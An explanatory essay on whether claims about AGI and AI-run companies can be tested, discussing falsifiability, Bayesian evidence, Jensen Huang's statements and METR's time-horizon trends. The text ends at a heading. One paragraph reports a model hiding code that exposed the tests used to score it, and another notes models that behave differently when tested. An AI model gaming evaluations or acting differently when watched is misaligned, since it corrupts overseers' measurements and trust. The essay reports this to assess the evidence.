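# Can claims about AGI and AI-run companies be tested on today's AI products?

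## The claims, and what counts as evidence for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. There is no agreed definition. One of the best known comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which sets the bar at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Company leaders and researchers make two claims in this area. One is that AI has reached AGI or soon will; Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, has said that it already has. The other is that AI will run companies, meaning that an AI system will decide what a business sells, at what price, how it spends its money and whom it employs, whoever does the physical and legal work. (A one-person company,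 in which a single human directs AI systems, is a weaker idea, since a human is still in charge.)

What a test on today's AI products shows about either claim depends on exactly what the claim says and how closely the product resembles what it describes. For example, anyone can rent an AI system today, give it a small shop to run and see whether the shop makes money. If the shop loses money, that might mean that AI will never run companies, that it cannot do so yet, or only that this product could not run this shop.

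The products in such tests are mostly agents. A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. An agent uses one or more model calls to act on the outside world. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent as receiving a task, tracking its progress, checking what its tools return and deciding whether to carry on, ask for information or stop. The tools might be a browser, an email account or a bank card. The software around the model is its harness, which controls what the model sees, which tools it may use and where it keeps its notes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) says a harness must at least supply memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools to act with, both of which the model lacks. It adds that researchers still draw the boundaries of the term differently. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the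 documentation for Claude Code, a programming product from the AI company Anthropic, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

### Four forms of claim

"AI will run companies" can mean at least four different things, and they differ in what could prove them wrong.

| Form | Example | What would refute it, and when |
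|---|---|---|
| True now | An AI on sale today can run a shop at a profit. | Repeated failure in fair trials, starting today |
| True by a date | An AI will run a shop at a profit by the end of 2030. | The absence of any such shop at the end of 2030, and nothing earlier |
| True some day | An AI will eventually run a shop at a profit. | Nothing, at any time |
| True if X | An AI could run a shop at a profit if it kept reliable accounts. | Failure in trials where the AI does keep reliable accounts, once someone arranges them |

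No observation could refute the undated claim that an AI will some day run a company, though a single success would confirm it. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" passes this test because one black swan would refute it. "Unicorns exist" fails because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, someone who fails to see a unicorn in one place has not shown that there are none anywhere else. Similarly, a year without an AI-run company does not show that there will be none in later years. The opposite claim, that no AI will ever run a company, could be refuted by one well-documented case but not proved by any number of bankrupt AI-run shops.

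The undated claim still has value. Popper thought that untestable claims could be meaningful and could become testable later. His example was Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the sun, which at first gave astronomers no prediction that could fail. They later worked out ways to test it. A believer in AI-run companies can make the claim testable by adding a date or naming something that should happen first.

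In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for every human function in organisations (discussed in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Humans still managed companies in 1985, but this alone did not refute him, because he had predicted a capability and had added that the prediction "says nothing of how we shall use them". He expected firms to give machines the work at which their relative advantage was greatest. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling staff grievances, firms would give the investments to the computers and leave the grievances to the executives,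 even though the computers were better at both. On that reasoning, an economy full of human managers is compatible with machines that could replace every one of them, so the prediction can only be tested by trying the machines on the work.

Simon's prediction still fails on a plain reading. "Every function" includes work with eyes, hands and legs, and Langlois judged in 2002 that machines were still far from matching people at such work. In a 1994 interview, Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which he said was off by a factor of four. Although the prediction had a date, Simon and his readers still disagreed about whether it had come true.

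Loosely defined words cause the same trouble. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, an opinion piece in *Management Science*, answers yes for each of three meanings of automation: systems planning, investment in the latest machines, and mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. A company with a planning department and a mainframe could meet all three. Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Forecasters now call such written rules resolution criteria.

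Claims about the present are the easiest to test. "An AI on sale today can run a shop" means that at least one product, in at least one harness, could do it, so one product's failure doesn't refute the claim. But the list of products on sale is finite, so repeated failures in fair trials can make the claim less plausible in a way they never could for a claim that an AI will run a shop "some day".

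A failed trial can also have several possible causes. The model may not have been capable enough, the harness may have lost the sales records, or the shop may have been in a hopeless spot. This is an example of what philosophers call the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that a prediction rests on many assumptions at once, and any of them may be at fault when it fails. Popper accepted such excuses only if they produced a new prediction that could itself fail. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Someone who blames the harness can likewise predict that the same model will make a profit with a proper ledger, then build the ledger and test the prediction. But calling the shop an unfair test without being able to describe a fair one makes the original claim untestable.

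### Four gaps between the product and the claim

Such excuses are often reasonable, because a product on sale today differs from the thing claimed in at least four ways.

The system tested may differ from the one the claim is about. A trial covers one model in one harness, while the claim is usually about future models, or about the best that anyone could get out of the present ones. *Beyond the Model* (2026) cites several recent studies in which an agent's performance depends on the harness as well as the model, then measures the separate effects of five harness components using two families of Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. That work concerns writing software, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to shopkeeping, but the general point still holds. A poor result from a good model in a bad harness understates what the model can do, and a good result may owe much to a harness that engineers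 built for that one job.

The task may be different too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in 2024 that an AI's mark in a human exam does not show that it can do what a person with the same mark could do. Exams such as the bar exam for lawyers cannot show whether a system can learn and adapt or has only absorbed the answers from its training data. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also keep an appointment and notice that a client is upset, so no one thinks to test for these abilities. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the difficulty remains. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world (quoted in Computer Weekly's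 *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

A test may last an afternoon or a month, but a company has to survive for years. Suppose that an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a ruinous mistake, and that each day is independent of the rest. It then has a 74% chance of lasting a month and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Real mistakes are not independent, and an agent that notices and repairs its own errors will do better, so the calculation is only a warning against assuming that a good month predicts a good year. A longer run also brings more unusual events. Langlois distinguishes variation within a known list, such as a customer choosing one of five processors for a new computer, from variation that nobody has listed in advance. Machines have long handled the first kind well. A shop may meet little else over a few weeks, but over several years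 it will face unlisted events such as a burst pipe, a lawsuit or a supplier that disappears.

Tests also differ from real companies in their surroundings. A real company has customers who haggle or cheat, staff who can resign, and a legal system that requires a responsible person to sign the lease. A simulation may have none of these, and a shop inside an AI company's own office has unusual customers. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. An agent's good behaviour in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company than it appears.

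The real world isn't necessarily harder for an AI agent than a test. Simon pointed out that people can make a machine work in a difficult environment by building a more adaptable machine or by simplifying the environment. Explorers relied on the adaptability of the human body to cross the American continent on foot, while railway companies laid tracks. Firms that want AI managers could also simplify the environment, by using suppliers who publish prices in a form that software can read and contracts that allow for an automated buyer. An agent that fails in a shop designed for a human manager might do well in one designed for an agent.

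### How far one result should move belief

No observation made now can refute a claim about ten years from now. It can still count for or against it, and the likelihood ratio gives the amount. This is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule for using it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives, is short:

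new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged. The encyclopedia's example uses American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that someone was in that age group multiplies the odds that they died by about ten.

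Suppose an AI-run shop loses money, and a reader had given the claim a 20% chance beforehand, or odds of 0.25. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

A loss today is only weak evidence against the claim that an AI will be able to run a shop in ten years, because the products on sale then may have little in common with today's. If the probability of a loss is, say, 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the ratio is 0.89, the odds fall to 0.22, and belief falls from 20% to about 18%. The same loss is much stronger evidence against the claim that an AI can run a shop today. A loss should be uncommon if that claim is true, with a probability of, say, 0.2, compared with 0.9 if it is false. The ratio is then 0.22, the odds fall to 0.056, and belief falls from 20% to about 5%.

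A profit would have been stronger evidence than the loss. With the same inputs, it would have doubled the odds of the ten-year claim, raising belief from 20% to 33%, and raised belief in the claim about today to 67%. The loss changed belief in the ten-year claim only a little because a loss was likely whether or not the claim was true.

The figure of 0.2 may be too low. It is reasonable only if a competent manager would rarely lose money in that particular shop. If half of all human shopkeepers would have lost money there, the right figure is closer to 0.5, and belief in the claim about today falls to 12% instead of 5%. This is why a trial needs a baseline, the result of a human or a simple rule on the same task.

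Ten losses, each with a ratio of 0.89, would lower belief in the ten-year claim to about 7%, but only if the losses were independent. Ten shops run by the same model in the same harness share the same weaknesses, so the nine losses after the first would add little evidence.

People may start with very different odds that a claim is true and still agree on how strongly a particular shop's results count for or against it. In the debate over AGI and AI-run companies, they often disagree on that too. Some think the claims are already true, some think measured trends support them, some think present failures contradict them, and some think they are too vague for any result to count. These groups disagree about what would qualify as AGI or as running a company, whether a high benchmark score predicts performance in a real business, and whether today's failures come from faults that newer models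 and better harnesses will fix.

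## The view that AI has already reached AGI and can run a company

Huang is the best-known person to have said that both claims are already true. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AGI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Fridman defined AGI as an AI system that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and build a team, which could include humans. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

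The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he quickly narrowed this claim. When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He was thinking of OpenClaw, an agent that can use models from any of the leading AI companies. He said it was "not out of the question" that such an agent could create a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that went out of business shortly afterwards. He added that most websites of the internet boom were no more sophisticated than what the agent could produce today. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

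Fridman had asked about starting, growing and running a company. Huang's example covers starting one and growing it briefly, but very little of running it. An app that sells with little effort for two months and then fails requires hardly any decisions about staff, spending or what to make next.

Few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, describes it as more specific than most definitions but also narrower, since a successful business may not need the full range of human cognitive skills. The definition is also too demanding in one respect, because hardly any human has built a billion-dollar company, and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence. Huang's "zero percent" is likewise less of a concession about AGI than it sounds, because 100,000 people picked at random would be very unlikely to build Nvidia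 either.

Huang returned to the subject in August, when an analyst on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) asked how AGI would affect demand for chips. He said that "for many tasks" AGI was already here, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". The qualifier "for many tasks" is odd, since "general" means most or all tasks. Eleven days later, on September 6, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released that week. He gave no definition this time, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. But if AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model released in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term.

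Others share his view. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI, and has compared Claude's coding with that of her company's top engineers. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* (2026), which argues that agents are the most likely route to AGI, quotes them but adds that very few researchers firmly accept that AGI has arrived.

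### The scholarly case

The most careful argument for the view comes from outside the AI companies, in a Comment that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in Nature in February 2026. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and reject requirements that they think people wrongly add to it. As Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the essay, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every task, think as humans do or surpass them. It does need breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance, within each.

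The four authors sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Other researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The authors hold that the best models have met the lower two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

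The authors think machines should be judged the way people judge one another, by inferring understanding from conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside the head. They use the same comparison to answer several objections. One is that models confidently state falsehoods, to which they reply that humans have false memories. Another is that models have no body, to which they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

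Philosophers commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* disagreed about the essay. Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous look-up table could in principle pair every typed question with a good answer, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When people infer intelligence from a stranger's behaviour, they also know that the stranger has a human brain, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to use that knowledge. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is enough to recognise an apple until the shopper learns that someone has been making convincing fakes.

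This is a serious objection to calling AI intelligent, but it has little bearing on whether AI can run a company. A look-up table that ran a shop at a profit would still pay its suppliers and satisfy its customers.

Another objection in the same discussion matters much more for companies. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and his colleagues accept that present models don't set independent goals as humans do, but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as an accurate source that speaks only when asked. Conner thought this reply needed much more argument. Even if the reply is right, a company advised by an oracle still needs someone else to notice its problems and ask about them.

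The authors also treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of it. So a reader could accept their whole argument and still doubt that any AI on sale could keep a shop open for a year. Software can supply some of the missing initiative. For example, a harness with a timer could prompt the model every morning to decide what the business should do next. The authors don't address whether the model's answers would amount to competent management over many months.

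The paper also uses some terms loosely. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critique that appeared within days, criticizes the authors for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, noted that they define the goal by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand that an intelligence have a body as a bias towards humans.

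### Whether one success would show skill

The case that AI can already run a company has to rest on something else, and Huang's remark about websites is a reasonable place to start. Current models can write a simple product's code and advertisements and answer its customers. Some simple products have made fortunes. Launching one costs little, so people can try many, and under Fridman's definition the AI may also hire humans for tasks it does badly.

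But even a company with a simple website has to find money, keep its customers and deal with competitors who copy it. For every simple website that made a fortune, others just as simple failed. Huang said he couldn't have predicted which ones would succeed, so luck probably had a lot to do with it.

Failure can't refute what Huang said either. If 100,000 agents launch apps and every app flops, it is still "not out of the question" that the next one will succeed. Similarly, anyone with a lottery ticket could become a millionaire, but that isn't evidence that they can earn a million. Fair trials could count against the claim "We've achieved AGI," because it is about what AI can do now, but not against Huang's defense of it, which is about what might happen.

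A success would prove surprisingly little too. Suppose that 100,000 agents each launch an app, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a viral hit through luck alone. These figures are invented for illustration. The chance that all of them miss is

(1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.14

so at least one hit would come in about 86% of cases. On average there would be two. The public would hear a great deal about the hits and almost nothing about the other 99,998 apps.

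Now suppose the agents are skilled, and each has ten times that chance, or 1 in 5,000. At least one hit is then practically certain. The likelihood ratio for "at least one agent had a hit" is therefore 1 divided by 0.86, or about 1.16. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the agents were skilled should raise that to only about 22%. The number of hits is far more informative, since skill would produce about twenty and luck about two, but interpreting it requires knowing how many agents tried.

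The same problem arises with AI's successes in mathematics. In August, after OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open conjectures, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. The article passes on a question from his frequent co-author Ernie Davis about how many conjectures OpenAI tried. Solving ten out of ten chosen at random would be amazing, and solving ten out of fifty picked as promising would still be amazing, but much less so. Solving ten out of 11,000 would reveal a good deal about the model's limits. The comparison with business is imperfect, because a correct proof is an achievement however many other attempts failed, whereas an app may go viral for reasons unrelated to its maker's merits.

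Real agents would not be independent either. If they all ran on the same model, many would have the same idea for an app and compete for the same customers. Hits would tend to come in clusters or not at all, so the chance of at least one hit would be lower than 86%.

Repeated success would be much better evidence of skill. If each of the 100,000 agents launched two apps, the chance that luck would give any one of them two hits out of two is only about 1 in 25,000. The second attempt would have to start afresh, though, because an agent with a famous first app already has money and an audience. (The same is true of human founders, whose second companies benefit from the first.)

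A fair trial would compare the agents' success rate with that of human founders who had similar products, starting money and time. A billion-dollar valuation is a poor measure of success because it is so rare. If human founders reached it once in 50,000 attempts and agents did so twice as often, 50,000 attempts by each would produce on average one human success and two AI successes, a difference that chance could easily create or hide. A more modest target, such as making a profit in the first year, would work better. If a quarter of human founders met that target and agents did so twice as often, 200 attempts by each would produce about 50 profitable human businesses and 100 profitable AI ones, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

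A defender might point out that relying on luck could be an excellent business when each attempt is cheap. At $100 per agent, 100,000 agents would cost $10 million, and two hits worth a billion dollars each would repay that many times over. But the investor who paid for the agents and decided how many to launch would be managing the business, and the AI would be doing product development for that investor.

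### Evidence, definition and financial interest

Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI.

Huang had a clear financial interest in declaring AGI. In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) earned $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue from data centers, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. In his post declaring AGI, Huang also said that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would come online next. In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, similarly calls OpenAI executives' talk of an AGI era a marketing strategy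 to attract investment.

The announcement is weak evidence because a chip seller has good reason to say that AGI has arrived whether or not it has, so he would be about as likely to say so either way. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, as The Next Web also says. The critics have their own stakes, though much smaller ones. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have described their public bet, in which Marcus says that AI will not manage eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027.

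Marcus argued in his August essay that people were inferring too much from Astra's mathematics. He called the model amazing, but thought it a fallacy to infer that a system that excels at one kind of thinking will excel at the rest. Mathematics might be special, he argued, because software can check a proof, so a developer can produce endless practice problems with answers that are certain to be correct. Nobody can do the same for a military strategy. The argument also applies to much of business. A company that raises its prices may wait months to see the effect, and even then won't know what would have happened if it had left them alone. This is a reason to doubt that skill at mathematics will carry over to management, but only a trial could show that a given model manages badly.

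Defenders of this view have a better answer than Huang's on how to define AGI. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, says it wrote down its criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. It defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and it expected AGI to arrive in stages. In a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra wrote its own software tools and learned during the session, but it retained nothing afterwards. Forrester judges that this only just meets the first stage. It accuses sceptics of raising the standard for AGI, because it considers several of the tasks in Marcus's bet closer to superintelligence.

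Writing the criteria down in advance meets Popper's requirement, and the complaint about moving goalposts has some merit. But Forrester's first stage describes a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most people would not call such a system general, and a system that needs close supervision is not running a company.

No one in this debate has pointed to an actual billion-dollar company built by an AI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Astra could build one in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, does so. Only a company built by an agent alone would be an AI-run company.

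Defenders can fairly reply that Astra had been on sale for less than a week when Luria spoke, and that human founders usually need years to build a company of that size. The lack of an example is therefore weak evidence that today's models can't do it, but it also means that no confirmed case shows they can. A defender who says the agents only need to improve a little first has given up the claim about today's AI and is predicting what later models will do.

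## The view that measured trends point to AGI and AI-run companies

People who hold this view think researchers have measured the rate of AI improvement, which is needed to predict what later models will do. They concede that a single product proves little, but they argue that giving the same test to a series of products shows how quickly results improve. Anyone can then extrapolate that rate to estimate when AI will be able to do a given job. On this view, an AI manager that loses money in 2026 is one early data point in an upward trend.

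The trend that proponents of this view cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its chart shows that the length of tasks the best models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, has called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. One METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

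In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) predicted that if the trend continued and their results applied to real software work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. AI companies extrapolate too. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

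These forecasts are about software and AI research. Applying them to companies requires the further argument that most of the work of running a business is done at a computer, so an AI that could do nearly all computer work could do most of that work too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to this decline. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses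 50%.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^b

The exponent b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In a risk report of May 2026, METR put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A curve through both figures has b = 2/3. For a 1.5-hour task, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the task length is 8, and 8^(2/3) is 4, so the odds of success are four to one, or 80%. For a 96-hour task, the same curve gives odds of one to four, or 20%.

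The same curve implies 99% success only for tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon itself, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Though the 44-second figure is only implied by the curve, a 12-hour horizon offers little reassurance to a business that needs an agent to be right almost every time.

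A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of roughly the length of its horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

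METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fitting a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update that used 228 tasks, gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. The doubling time is 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

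### What the latest figures imply

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

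This is faster than METR's first paper suggested. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Doubling every seven months, that horizon would have reached about ten hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, compared with about forty hours in a work week. The tasks have changed since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but people who extrapolated this trend have so far tended to be too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a single model released in February had a horizon halfway to the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for the end of the year.

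A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a work week, so going from a work week to a work year takes 5.6 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work year around May 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there around the end of 2029.

METR itself lists many reasons for caution about the numbers behind these dates. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed had no background on the project, which made them more like new hires than experienced staff. Experienced staff would finish sooner. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the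 times for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates too.

When growth is exponential, a constant error in the measured horizons has little effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend line on a log scale. If the horizons are 2.3 times too high, the forecast dates slip by about four months.

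Requiring higher reliability also pushes the predicted date back. If the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length three doublings later, or about 11 months. On the curve above, the 99% horizon would be about three years behind. So someone who accepts the trend can agree that today's agents are unreliable and still expect reliable ones by the early 2030s.

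Errors that change over time are more serious, and cheating may be a source of them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. METR said the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs with cheating. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss some of it, the measured trend will be steeper than the real one.

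The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. This unevenness can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to forty hours, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

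### The Remote Labor Index

Another series measures work closer to ordinary business. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for the company's new model.

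The conditions of the two tests may have differed. The first figure comes from the researchers who built the index, and the second from Anthropic, which sells the model. Developers also had a year to improve harnesses between the tests. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into an answer, and the other models at the highest effort available. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Either the new model is far better at such projects or the test conditions account for some of the jump.

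A simple way to extend the two scores, taken at face value, is with another logistic curve, on which the odds of success grow by the same factor every month. The odds rose from 0.026 (a score of 2.5%) to 0.70 (a score of 41.3%) in 13 months, a 27-fold increase, or about 29% a month. A score of 90% means odds of 9, another 13-fold increase, which would take ten months at the same pace.

That curve is based on the assumption that the score can approach 100%. A logistic curve that levels off at 50% also passes through the same two points.

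| Date | Curve with no ceiling below 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | 30% | 35% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| February 2027 | 60% | 47% |
| May 2027 | 76% | 49% |
| September 2027 | 90% | 50% |

Two points are too few to show which of these curves is right, or to rule out any other ceiling above 41.3%. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a curve that levels off to its time horizons. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

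A third point doesn't help much. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, is listed at 20.8% in Anthropic's table, well below both curves. The curve without a ceiling reaches 90% in early 2028 if it is drawn through that point and the first one, or in April 2027 if it is drawn through that point and the last one.

An AI whose score levelled off near 50% might still be as good as the average freelancer on these projects. If a second professional of equal skill redid every project, about half of the results would be better than the first professional's, assuming no ties, so the second professional would also score about 50%. An AI that reached 90% would be much better than the average freelancer. Without scores for professionals redoing the same projects, it is hard to say what score the AI needs.

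### Whether all work improves at the same rate

One objection, which extends Marcus's point about mathematics to the whole trend, is that AI may be improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to score. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task and so works best where answers are easy to check. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks with clear answers, so their tests may consist largely of the tasks where AI improves fastest.

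METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored and found were all not useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

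Someone who believes in the trend would reply that these results show only the present level of ability, which is rising here too. A year ago, METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates the best, from Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", though METR's staff would not use them. The Remote Labor Index also supports this reply, because its projects are paid commissions and the score on them rose sixteenfold in about a year. But each commission comes with a brief, so the index doesn't test whether a model can decide what to commission, which somebody in a business has to do.

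*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the most direct evidence against the reply. Naam, an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a time horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

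If those gaps were constant, they would delay the forecasts by only 18 or 19 months. Naam argues that they are growing. Between June and October, the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Such evidence could defeat the trend argument, because the gap will keep widening if the growth rates stay different, but so far it covers only four months at one company.

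Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The longer horizons are converted from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR on these models. He also discusses whether some of the employees' tasks were impossible. If no one could do a quarter of what employees ask for, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. A fair comparison would need people to attempt the same requests.

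### Whether the growth can last

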